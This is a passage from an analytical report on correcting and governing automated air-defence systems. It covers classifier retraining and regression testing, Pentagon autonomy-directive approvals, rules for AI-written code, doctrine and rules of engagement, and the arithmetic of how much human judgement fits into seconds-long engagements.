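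Rewriting code suits a fault that a programmer can describe exactly, such as the missing map warning. Another example is the known arithmetic error in Patriot, which the Army compensated for by changing the code.

Retraining suits faults that nobody can describe as a rule, such as a classifier confusing a survey drone with an attack drone of similar shape. Even then, a rule outside the model may be the better first correction, because engineers can state exactly what the rule will do, which they can't for a retrained model. For example, the software could compare each "hostile" label with the base's own flight schedule and withhold the label when the two conflict.

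### What retraining can break

A trained model uses the same internal numbers to recognise every object. When engineers adjust those numbers so that the model recognises a survey drone, they can also change how it classifies cruise missiles. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, training on new data wipes out the model's earlier abilities.

An update can raise a model's average score and still weaken the defence of a base. Suppose the old model labels 9,700 of 10,000 stored recordings correctly and the new one labels 9,800 correctly. The new model may have corrected 250 of the old one's errors while mislabelling 150 recordings that the old one got right. If 40 of those 150 are cruise missiles, the base is worse off with the new model despite its higher score. Testers therefore need to list every recording that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

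Rare cases cause a different problem, because there are too few of them for both training and testing. Say the base has 12 recordings of its survey drone. If engineers use all 12 for training, they have none left to test whether the model has learned to recognise the drone or has only memorised those flights. If they train on eight and the model gets the other four right, its true error rate on that drone could plausibly be as high as 53 per cent. Altered copies of the recordings, with added noise or a different height, give the model more to train on, but they are not independent tests.

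The shortage of recordings also makes it hard to test whether retraining has worsened a model's performance on threats it could already recognise. If retraining has raised the model's miss rate for a rare missile from 1 to 3 per cent, and the archive holds 50 recordings of that missile, the retrained model still has a 22 per cent chance of missing none of them.

The model can also learn the wrong thing from the new examples. If all 12 flights took place over the same runway in the morning, it may learn the background as much as the drone. If it learns the drone, it may label an enemy drone of the same commercial type "friendly". And if engineers take their labels from the crew's decisions, they will train the model to treat the operator's mistaken "hostile" as correct.

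Crews need to know when a model has been retrained, even if the new version is better. An operator may have learned over months that outputs scored 0.9 are almost always right, but the new version may give that score to many more outputs, including more wrong ones.

Before a new model replaces the old one, engineers can test it on a set of critical recordings that are never used for training and that every new version must handle correctly. They can also run both models on live tracks without showing the new model's answers to the crew. If the two disagree on 40 of 5,000 tracks in a week, analysts can examine those 40 instead of all 5,000. The comparison won't reveal errors that both models make, and in peacetime it will include hardly any real attacks.

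### Repeating the tests

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. With conventional software, engineers can replay a recorded raid through the old and new versions and investigate every difference. However, these tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. After Dhahran, the Patriot office ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times. The air base's engineers should likewise add the old map to their permanent tests, so that they will notice if a later version loses the warning.

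The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires retesting for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Any change made after the formal operational trial that comes before full fielding must go through appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, and look for new operating states.

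An operating state is a condition the system can be in, such as "automatic mode, data link lost". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new or altered state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, for example by letting it switch itself to automatic when the link fails, the whole system may need another operational trial. Scaling the tests this way is sensible for conventional software but suits a retrained classifier badly, because the classifier can have the same states and still produce different outputs in all of them.

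For weapons that use AI, the directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Those tests cover how fast engineers can make a correction, but testers still have to check each correction separately.

For a case like Dhahran, the directive's most useful clause requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, even if the software stays the same. Patriot's move from short stays in Europe to fixed sites in Saudi Arabia was such a change. A change in policy can also create a need for new tests. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that guidance signed in December 2025 expanded the area around American bases that commanders may defend against drones and named unauthorised surveillance as a threat. Software tuned for tracks at the fence may now have to distinguish threats from hobby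 drones over a nearby town.

### Who has to approve the change

A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An updated weapon can need both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so a programme office that has retrained a classifier must judge for itself whether the change requires new approval, though it can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

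Much of air defence does not need this senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as weapons that choose and attack targets under an operator's supervision to defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption covers only "materiel" targets, a term the directive leaves to another document to define. Drones and missiles clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether crewed aircraft do. The exemption saves time where speed matters, but it also means that the three officials may never see a retrained model that could mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

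Changing a setting can take a weapon outside the exemption. Just Security describes Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself, although its operators reportedly approve each attack. If a commander removed that approval step, the weapon would move into a different category even if its code stayed the same. The directive requires commanders to get the senior approval before they modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

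Lawyers review more changes than the senior officials do. The services must arrange a legal review of any intended modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and the clause sets no minimum size. A lawyer should need very little time to review an added warning about an old map, but much more to review a new threshold that makes more airliners appear hostile.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing changes, so an urgent update still has to go through regression tests.

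These rules come from the 2023 edition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new edition, due by early September 2026, with a review every year after that. The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a national security AI system, according to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). This prevents a supplier from changing a crew's classifier without warning. But the supplier may be the only organisation able to retrain the model, so contracts will have to let it prepare a new version and let the government decide when to install it.

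### When AI writes the correction

Programmers increasingly use AI to write code, including fixes. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) in force since 8 September, encourages this and sets conditions. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies. They must treat it as "unverified input" and put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the document as suggesting that staff could be held responsible if things go wrong.

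The approval rule depends on somebody recognising which functions are critical to safety. A change to a display can affect safety even though programmers may regard it as cosmetic. On the USS Vincennes, the ship's computer held the airliner's correct altitude, but the large screens had no room to show it. An air defence office would be wise to treat anything the operator sees before firing as critical. It should also keep each change small, because a reviewer who has to approve 3,000 lines of plausible code by a deadline may not check them properly, just as an operator may not check each label in a queue of plausible "hostile" labels.

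The instruction also covers AI inside the finished product. Before deployment, the responsible organisation must set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability and verify that the capability meets them. It must continue to monitor those benchmarks in operation. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If a fault appears later, that record would help an analyst check whether an AI tool wrote both the faulty code and the test that missed it.

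Under this instruction, testing is continuous rather than a single check at the end. Operational testers must accept automated test results as evidence if the tests are realistic enough. This approach suits software that changes weekly, but for a weapon, someone must still decide that a particular version is good enough to control a launcher.

### Installing it at every unit

A software correction has no effect until units install it. During the Gulf War, a Patriot battery had to shut down for at least one to two hours to install each new version of its software, according to GAO. The Army changed the software six times during the conflict, so a battery that installed every version was out of action for a total of at least six to twelve hours.

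Commanders can reduce the risk by updating one battery at a time while neighbouring batteries cover its area. This also gives the first battery a chance to find new faults before they reach the others. For some days, however, units running different versions will exchange tracks, and a label that is tentative in one version may appear as a firm identification in another. Testers need to try the old and new versions together as well as separately.

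The release office should keep a list of units and mark each one as finished only when the unit reports the version number shown on its own screen. Shipping records are a poor substitute because a correction can be released before units have it running, as happened with the Patriot correction on 16 February 1991.

Confirming a change takes a few minutes if the engineers have prepared for it. At the air base, the crew would deliberately load the previous day's map and check whether the new warning appears. For a retrained model, the crew could replay a few standard recordings and compare the answers with a printed list to check that the right model is running with the right settings. The crew also needs to be able to restore the previous version. The September instruction requires rollback and recovery, which for a trained model means keeping the old version, its settings and its data together.

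### Updates in wartime

Documented wartime updates vary enormously in speed, partly because they are different kinds of change.

| Change | Time | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| All Patriot software changes for the Gulf War | Six versions in about seven months | GAO |
| Patriot clock correction | 5 days from Israeli data to release, 15 to reach Dhahran | GAO |
| AI tool that sends threat intelligence to aircrews, Iran war, 2026 | In use from the first day | The general whose command built it |

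The third case comes from Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that Conley's staff realised on the war's first day that drones and other aircraft were at risk. A small team used AI to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and send it to cockpits and ground control stations. The tool did this in two to three seconds, whereas people had needed 20 to 30 minutes.

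Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. He gave no number and did not explain how his command estimated what Iran would have shot down without the tool. He was also describing his own command's work to the senators who oversee it. GAO's dates are better evidence because its auditors checked them against Army documents and had no stake in the programme.

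The two cases also carried different risks. Conley's team added a tool alongside the existing systems, and if it failed to pass on a threat, the crew was hardly worse off than during the old 20-minute wait. A false warning might send an aircraft on a detour. An error in Patriot's code can leave a barracks undefended or kill a friendly pilot, so a team that can safely improvise a tool like Conley's in a day should not expect to change Patriot's code the same way.

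Dated accounts that follow a fault all the way to an installed correction are hard to find for Ukraine or for Israel's recent wars.

### Fast release or thorough testing

Whether to release a correction at once or test it for longer depends on how much harm each day of delay would do. Suppose a fault causes one wrong engagement across the force every 50 days, or 0.02 a day. A correction is ready, but it has a 10 per cent chance of containing a new fault that would cause one wrong engagement before anybody noticed. Another week of testing would catch half of such faults.

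cost of a week's delay = 7 × 0.02 = 0.14 wrong engagements

benefit of a week's testing = 0.5 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.05 wrong engagements

On these figures, the force should release the correction now. But if a workaround prevents nine out of ten of the old errors, the harm from a week's delay is only 0.014, and the force should test the correction first. A good interim warning therefore protects crews and gives the force time to test. At Dhahran, regular restarts would have prevented nearly all the harm from waiting for the new software.

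The figures in a real case will be guesses, and the worst outcomes should carry extra weight. A new fault that stops every launcher in the force during a raid would count for far more than one wrong engagement.

American policy in 2026 favours speed. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems dated 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that he also called for a single approval process for tested, validated systems. It is meant to cut the time needed to get an "authority to operate", the permission to run software on military networks, from months to days or weeks. Under the memorandum, a counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, keeps shared technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that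 one base should not have to repeat another's analysis.

That sharing is probably the best part of the policy, because it saves time without removing a test. The faster permission is harder to judge. A system that was "tested and validated" in June may have a retrained classifier by October, and the faster permission is safe only if somebody has repeated the tests since the retraining. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* similarly points out that checking the standards in the June memorandum will require independent evaluators, a test range and skilled staff.

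Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

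Recording the harm caused by delays is reasonable, since nobody at Dhahran was tracking it. But neither of Vincent's accounts mentions a record of faulty updates that were approved. An official who holds back an update for another week of tests will therefore appear in the register, while one who approves a faulty update may not. The task force could record faulty releases in the same register.

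## Writing the lesson into doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement

A software update can add a warning for the air base's crew when its map is out of date, but the crew still needs a written rule on whether it may fire based on a label from an old map. The staff can put that rule in a tactics bulletin, in the rules of engagement or in doctrine, and the choice determines who must obey it, how soon it reaches crews and how long it stays in force.

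### Choosing the document

One way to decide where a lesson belongs is to consider what would make it obsolete. A lesson that the next software version would make obsolete concerns a quirk of one system and belongs in a bulletin, while one that would still hold with a different radar and a different crew is a principle and belongs in doctrine. A limit on when crews may shoot belongs in the rules of engagement however long it lasts, because those rules are orders.

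Two American texts govern most of the drafting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Development* (2023) covers that service's doctrine and tactics, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) covers doctrine for all the services. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) produces tactics that several services share, and its *Latest Tactical Bulletin* explains the newest and lightest kind of document.

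| Document | Who drafts it | Who approves it | How binding it is | Time to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-service tactical bulletin | ALSSA, from methods that units have worked out | Nobody approves it as doctrine | Not authoritative; for training and exercises only | No published limit |
| Air Force tactics manual for a weapon | Experts on that weapon | The major command's director of operations | Tactical doctrine; should agree with higher doctrine | No deadline |
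| Rules of engagement | Operations staff and military lawyers | The joint force commander or a higher authority | Orders | Minutes for a weapons control status, longer for most other rules |
| Air Force doctrine | LeMay Center | The Chief of Staff, who can delegate | Official advice | No deadline; a review if two years pass without one |
| Joint doctrine | A lead service, command or Joint Staff office | A Joint Staff director, for most publications | Official guidance | 300 days for a revision, 100 for a change |

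The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Doctrine Primer* describes doctrine as "authoritative, but not directive". Doctrine is normally the best way to proceed, and a commander who departs from it should have clear and compelling operational reasons. Crews have no such freedom with rules of engagement, so a limit on firing is weaker in a doctrine manual than in an order.

A crew can practise a new drill from a multi-service bulletin, but the bulletin doesn't authorise it to use the drill on a real watch. The restriction is sensible because ALSSA collects these methods before anyone has refined them and marks possible conflicts with doctrine in cautions and warnings. But to deal with the old map, the base needs something that applies at once, such as an order from its own commander or a message from the office that owns the software.

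Even finding the right office can be difficult. The 2023 Air Force instruction names the 561st Weapons Squadron in Nevada as publisher of the tactics manuals for weapons, but the service inactivated that squadron on 29 September 2025 (Amador Paulino, 2025, *561st Weapon Squadron inactivation*).

### One finding, written three ways

Suppose the analysts at the air base find that the software classified a friendly drone as hostile because its map was a day old, and that the operator could not see the map's age. This finding would produce quite different texts in doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement.

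- **Bulletin:** "Software version 6.1 does not check the date of its airspace map. Load the current map at every shift change and after every corridor change. Until you have checked the date, treat a 'hostile' label on a slow drone near the runway as unconfirmed. Discard this bulletin once version 6.2 is running."
- **Rule of engagement:** "Within 15 kilometres of a friendly base, do not fire on a small drone until two independent sources identify it as hostile. A position outside the mapped corridors does not count as a source. This rule does not limit self-defence."
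- **Doctrine:** "Automated identification depends on information that people supply and that goes out of date. Commanders should name someone to keep it current, and crews should be able to see its age before they act on it."

The bulletin names a software version and includes an end date. The rule uses "do not" and doesn't mention software, so it still applies if the crew switches to manual identification. The doctrinal text uses "should" and leaves out drones, maps and distances. A satellite operator could use it too, because a satellite's predicted position also gets less reliable as the last measurement ages.

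Each text would work poorly in another document. If the software quirk went into joint doctrine, programmers might fix it long before the manual was published, and crews would go on distrusting a system that now worked. If the two-source limit appeared only in doctrine, a commander could set it aside on a busy night without disobeying an order. A rule that commanders must appoint a map officer would be little help to a crew with a minute to decide.

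The rule is also the only one of the three that can let a real attack through. It adds little risk against something like the survey drone, which needs eight minutes to cover the 12 kilometres from first detection. But a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour that the radar first detects 5 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, and the second source may not respond in time. The staff should therefore test the rule in an exercise that includes real threats before the commander signs it.

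### How long a revision takes

In the Air Force, a proposal for new doctrine needs a general's endorsement. The LeMay Center then checks whether the proposal concerns specific operations and effects, whether it is operational rather than tactical, whether existing doctrine already covers it, and whether there is enough material to need its own discussion. A bulletin about version 6.1 would be rejected as tactical. The principle about ageing information would qualify as operational, but there might not be enough material for a separate discussion, in which case it could become a paragraph in an existing publication.

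The centre's writers search the lessons files, send a draft to the major commands and resolve the comments, which can conflict. Lawyers and public affairs staff review the draft last. LeMay Center's *Part II-Inside the Engine Room* (2026) describes the writers going over individual sentences aloud to find ways that someone under pressure could misread them. This care is worthwhile but takes time, and the instruction sets no deadline for any of these steps.

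The Joint Staff has tried to revise doctrine faster. Its November 2025 manual introduced the 300-day revision and the 100-day change, has a separate process for urgent changes, and no longer requires colonels or their civilian equivalents at the working groups. Software can still change much faster. At the rate of Patriot's software updates during the Gulf War, eight new versions would come out during one 300-day revision. In the Air Force, a lesson can take 288 days to reach senior leaders, so if the revision began only then, the whole process could take 588 days.

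Revising doctrine has sometimes taken years. In August 1985 the US Air Force's headquarters staff finished a draft to replace the service's 1984 manual of basic doctrine. A research centre at the Air Force's university objected that the draft focused too narrowly on one large war against an industrialised enemy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, revised versions stalled in review, the research centre got permission in 1988 to write a competing draft, and the service cancelled the first effort in 1989. The delay came from a disagreement about which war to prepare for, and a faster timetable would not have settled it.

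Publishing doctrine online removed a different delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Doctrine Next* describes a project, approved in 2012, that moved Air Force doctrine to digital form so that one update could change related texts at the same time. The LeMay Center can now make small, uncontentious changes without another round of comments. Agreeing on contentious changes takes longer, and one of the most contentious questions is who may let a machine fire.

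### What the AI doctrine note can settle

A doctrine note is a quicker way to publish on a subject that is still changing. The Joint Staff calls its notes a "short-term, bridging solution" for a gap and says they are neither authoritative nor approved doctrine. The LeMay Center's *INFORM* describes the Air Force's notes as a short format for delivering insights quickly.

Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, on AI, published on 8 April 2025, has an appendix for judging whether an AI tool suits a task. It leaves much of that judgement to the airman using the tool. This is reasonable for software that summarises documents, because the airman can check the summary against the original. The judgement is harder for a classifier in an air defence system, because the operator can't see its error rate. The office that tested the classifier would have to supply that figure before the operator could apply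 such a checklist well.

A doctrine note can give people shared terms and a list of questions to ask, but it can't give a crew engagement authority, which comes from the commander, or exempt a weapon from the reviews in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. A staff officer also couldn't use a note's wording on human judgement to overrule a commander who had ordered automatic mode.

Notes can quickly lead to firmer doctrine when the leadership wants it. In March 2020 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a note on joint all-domain operations, which combine air, land, sea, space and cyber forces. A full doctrine annex followed on 1 June, according to a list of news items from the 960th Cyberspace Wing. The LeMay Center's list of releases up to July 2026 includes no such successor to the AI note, which appeared fifteen months earlier. That may be wise, given how much the tools changed in those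 months, but airmen might want firmer doctrine than a note.

### Air Force Doctrine 2035

The LeMay Center's *Air Force Doctrine 2035* describes the Air Force's largest attempt to write doctrine ahead of the equipment. Over 11 months, the staff worked with government, companies and universities to study technologies that might upset current doctrine. They covered five fields: AI and automation, advanced materials and production, biotechnology and neuroscience, quantum science, and robotics and miniaturisation.

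A three-day wargame followed at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama on 21–23 April 2026, set in the Indo-Pacific in 2035. The centre kept it unclassified so that people from industry and universities could play. The teams first divided a limited budget among the technologies, so paying for one advantage meant accepting a risk elsewhere. They then built a force from the capabilities their purchases made available and took it through scenarios on air superiority, homeland defence, long-range strike, supply under attack and information operations. In the supply scenario, the teams set out their base defences and dispersal plans, and the game then jumped forward in time to show how these fared under drone swarms, sabotage and missile fire.

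Several of the questions are central to automated air defence. The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame*, the invitation to players, lists "authorities for automated target selection, deconfliction, and strike approval" and a policy for delegating mission command to machines. Mission command means that a commander states the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The primer adds the question of whether networks that link sensors to weapons at machine speed will need more central control or less. Another of its questions is how AI will change the balance between directing each aircraft by radar and radio and keeping aircraft apart with routes agreed in advance.

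The published conclusions are broader than the questions. The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame Pressure-Tests Tomorrow’s Doctrine* reports that a team with the most lethal strike force on paper could still lose the ability to fly missions if it had spent too little on detection, base defence or supply. It also concludes that doctrine must be specific about authorities and decision processes, because ambiguity paralyses people under pressure. The LeMay Center's *Part VI-Tested, Not Imagined* (July 2026) says that teams found central control too slow and moved towards mission command, and that future doctrine must preserve mission command.

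The point about base defence is convincing, partly because it follows from the budget and would hold for many kinds of equipment. The conclusion about central control needs more support. By the centre's own account, commanders who asked for more data were penalised because the clock kept running while they waited. That rule favours whoever decides fastest, but real crews can do harm by deciding fast, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did. It is unclear from the accounts of the wargame whether it counted friendly aircraft shot down, so they can't be used to judge the harm from faster decisions.

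They also leave out how many people played and how often each way of organising command succeeded. The game was short for the number of subjects it covered. The LeMay Center timetable lists two and a half hours for the final turn and two hours for the closing discussion, both on the last day. That is enough time for experienced people to find out which questions they disagree on. The lists of questions are the most useful thing the project has published, but they are weak evidence for any particular answer about automatic fire.

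The LeMay Center planned to publish academic papers and a doctrine note from the project and to hold a summit for senior leaders. No doctrine note from the project appears in the center's July list of releases. The July article also raises the idea of replacing fixed dates for updating doctrine with software that monitors events and flags when a text needs attention. Software could be good at detecting that need, for example by finding that forty lessons in the database contradict one paragraph. Commanders would still need to know which wording was in force on a given day, as would investigators years later.

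### Automatic fire in current doctrine

The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargaming* says the results will inform new doctrine on counterair operations, the Air Force's term for defeating enemy aircraft and missiles. The centre's releases from February 2024 to July 2026 don't include a new counterair publication, but they do include a September 2025 publication on airspace control. A month earlier, the centre released an advisory on airspace below the coordinating altitude, the height that separates low-flying users such as helicopters and small drones from the traffic above. The air base's crew shot down its own drone in that low airspace.

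U.S. Army doctrine controls automatic fire largely through orders, such as "engage hold" and the weapons control statuses. These orders suit a machine that behaves as its crew expects, but they help less when the machine mislabels an object, because the crew won't think to give the order unless it doubts the label.

The Space Force's training command develops the service's doctrine under the Department of the Air Force directive. Useful doctrine for satellites would specify how sure operators must be about the cause of a fault before software may respond. A needless manoeuvre uses fuel that is hard to replace, and another government may misread it.

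### NATO, Britain, India and China

Other governments publish more about what they permit than about how crews should fight with automation. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One, governability, requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO doctrine is separate from these principles and needs agreement among the allies, who can record reservations. The LeMay Center supplies the chief American delegate to the alliance's air operations working group, so the United States has a direct way to propose its own wording.

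Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which it said could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Under the second option, an air defence commander could meet the requirement by restricting automatic mode to ballistic missiles for one hour, without anyone approving each shot. The 2022 statement is policy, whereas Britain's 2018 paper on human-machine teaming was a concept note, which explores ideas without making them doctrine.

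The most recent large test came in May 2025, when India defended itself against drones and missiles during fighting with Pakistan. It used two linked networks, the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System and the army's Akashteer. Official accounts praise both, but that praise doesn't show how often identifications were wrong. The air force's public doctrine predates the fighting, so it can't include lessons from it.

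China's 2019 defence white paper forecast that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. The regulations that Chinese units fight by are secret, so foreign scholars rely heavily on textbooks from military academies. These textbooks indicate what officers study, but they are poor evidence of what a missile battery is allowed to do by itself.

### Should doctrine wait for proof?

American texts differ on whether doctrine should come before or after the evidence. The Air Force instruction makes "historically proven best practices" the foundation of doctrine and classes anything unproven as a concept, which needs rigorous testing before adoption. The Doctrine 2035 project instead aims to write down future best practice before a war forces the change. Joint Staff doctrine rests on existing capabilities, but since November 2025 its publications can also carry a chapter on the future and describe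 emerging practices.

Patriot is a good reason for waiting for evidence before writing doctrine. The US Army taught its crews to trust the system before anyone had evidence from a sky as crowded with friendly aircraft as Iraq's in 2003, and that guidance was wrong for that war.

Yet engineers make design choices whether or not doctrine exists, so doctrine written after a system enters service can only help crews live with the design. If the Navy had first adopted the principle that anyone deciding whether to fire must be able to see whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, it could have written that requirement into the contract for the USS Vincennes's large screens. Instead, the recommendation came only after the ship had shot down an airliner.

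Much of the dispute goes away if doctrine writers separate requirements for the system from permissions for crews to rely on it. They can set a requirement such as "Crews should be able to see the age of the information" early, because it does not depend on how good the classifier is and wastes only a little screen space if it turns out to be unnecessary. They should wait before granting a permission such as "Crews may accept a hostile label without a second source". That is safe only if the labels are nearly always right in the sky the crew is watching, and showing this could take thousands of runs without an error.

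The air base could therefore propose its sentence on ageing information now, in time for the contract for its next air defence system. It would have to wait for the trials before proposing a sentence that allows the system to fire on the basis of labels it assigned itself.

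## Deciding what the machine may do when there are only seconds

The air base's survey drone needed eight minutes to reach the runway, long enough for somebody to check a map or telephone the survey team. A cruise missile allows far less time. Suppose one flies at 250 metres a second, about the speed of an airliner. The radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, and the interceptor must hit it before it comes within 5 kilometres. The missile covers the 20 kilometres between those points in 80 seconds. Tracking and identification take 15 of those seconds, and the interceptor's flight takes another 20.

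time to decide = (detection range − closest safe range) ÷ speed − tracking and identification − interceptor flight

(25,000 − 5,000) ÷ 250 − 15 − 20 = 45 seconds

In 45 seconds, an operator can send a friend-or-foe query, look at the airspace map and check with a colleague. If ten missiles arrive together, one operator has an average of 4.5 seconds for each.

The operator has even less time than that, because they don't know beforehand which tracks are missiles. With 20 friendly aircraft in the same airspace, they have 45 seconds to judge 30 tracks, or 1.5 seconds each. A commander who wants time for a second shot must reserve at least 25 of those seconds for seeing that the first missed and flying the second interceptor, which leaves at most 20 seconds for the whole raid.

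| Change | Total time (seconds) | Left to decide | Per missile, if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Radar detects the missile at 40 km | 140 | 105 | 10.5 |
| Radar detects it at 15 km | 40 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Missile flies at 500 m/s | 40 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Missile flies at 750 m/s | 27 | None; 8 seconds short | None |
| Software identifies the track 10 seconds sooner | 80 | 55 | 5.5 |
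| Two operators share the tracks | 80 | 45 | 9 |

Doubling the missile's speed halves the total time but cuts the time to decide by eight-ninths, because the other steps take as long as before. A second operator helps against a raid if the two examine different tracks, but doesn't help against a single fast missile.

Earlier detection gains the most. Against a low-flying missile, the limit is often the curve of the Earth. With heights in metres, a radar's horizon in kilometres is roughly

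4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 16 metres above the sea can therefore see a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 kilometres away. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon is about 234 kilometres away. Even if that radar detected missiles at only half that distance, an operator facing ten of them would have about 41 seconds for each. A radar in the air can do more to preserve human judgement than faster software on the ground.

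Extra time does not guarantee a good decision, though. The captain of the USS Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds, nearly five times as long as the operator in this example, and still shot down an airliner.

### From approving each shot to automatic fire

If a proper check of one track takes 15 seconds, the operator can check three of the ten missiles in time. The ways of sharing the decision with a machine differ mainly in what happens to the other seven.

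Requiring a person to approve each shot suits a single unidentified aircraft near an air route, where holding fire is usually right and there is time to look. In a raid, a missile may arrive while the operator is still reading, or the operator may accept everything to keep up. If there are ten tracks and time to examine only three, the other seven get through unless the operator approves those shots unchecked, in which case the log records ten human decisions. Under this rule, a launcher that has lost its link to the operator can't fire at all.

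Under a veto, the system fires at all ten targets unless the operator stops it. The operator still has time to check only three, so the veto adds no judgement. The only change is that the system fires at the other seven unchecked, and it keeps defending the base if the operator is distracted. But a veto is useful only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it before the interceptor arrives. On the USS Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed between such a warning and an order to stop.

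Whether an unexamined track should draw fire depends on how likely it is to be hostile and how bad each mistake would be. If p is the chance that the track is hostile, firing does less expected harm than waiting when

p > harm of a wrong shot ÷ (harm of a wrong shot + harm of a missed threat)

A commander who considers a wrong shot and a missed missile equally bad should fire when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds 50 per cent. If a wrong shot could destroy an airliner, and the commander considers that 20 times worse than letting one missile through, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. If the wrong shot would destroy only a cheap survey drone, and the commander considers that a hundredth as bad as a missile strike, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. These figures leave out the price of the interceptor and the chance that it misses, but they still show why a base might reasonably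 let the machine fire on small drones over its runway unless a person vetoes the shot, and require a person's approval before it fires on anything large enough to carry passengers.

A third arrangement is to approve tracks as a group. The software presents the raid as one item, such as "ten missiles, same heading, same speed", and the operator has all 45 seconds to make one decision. This works when the tracks are alike. But if each track has an independent 2 per cent chance of being friendly, a group of ten has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one friendly aircraft. The software also selects which tracks to group, so the screen should highlight any that differs from the rest, such as one that is climbing while the others fly level.

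Commanders can also make the decision in advance and limit it, usually by area, time, target type and threat level. An order might read: "From 22.00 to 23.00 the system may fire automatically at ballistic missiles heading for the base. All other tracks need approval." The commander can write this in the afternoon, with a lawyer and the flight schedule at hand.

Good limits work because they change the mix of tracks that the machine may shoot at. A classifier that correctly identifies 99 per cent of tracks still raises mostly false alarms when nearly every track is friendly. During a raid, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, perhaps 50 of 60 tracks are hostile, and about 99.8 per cent of the tracks that the same classifier flags as hostile will be hostile.

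Each limit has its own weakness:

- Area depends on the map, and the air base's map was out of date.
- A time limit can expire during the raid, or friendly jets can return before it does. The crew of the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.
- Target type depends on the classifier. Patriot displayed the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so a "missiles only" limit would not have protected it.
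- An enemy can raise the threat level with cheap decoys and wait for the defenders to shoot at their own aircraft.

Combining limits helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. An order barring automatic fire along the Tornado's return route would have protected the aircraft even though it was mislabelled, if the planners had marked that route and the battery's coverage on the same map.

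In full automatic mode, the system engages anything that meets its criteria, and nobody has to watch each engagement. This may be the only choice when there is no time for a person to decide, as with the missile at 750 metres a second. But it can repeat an error many more times than an operator who misreads one track, because faulty software can fire on every similar track, at every battery running that version, until somebody switches it off. If a battery fires every five seconds, waiting half a minute to switch it off allows six shots.

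### What the American directive requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive concerns the weapon's design and leaves open how much judgement is appropriate. A Pentagon official's assurance that an operator is always in the loop therefore goes beyond what the directive requires.

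The phrase has drawn criticism for years. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 edition had copied it from the 2012 original and missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. The vagueness is useful because a level of judgement that suits one unidentified aircraft would be unworkable against ten missiles. But an officer could also defend almost any of the arrangements above as "appropriate".

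Other, more exact clauses require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intend, or else to stop or request further input from the operator. This is close to delegating decisions in advance, within limits. The screen must show clearly which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will perform, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

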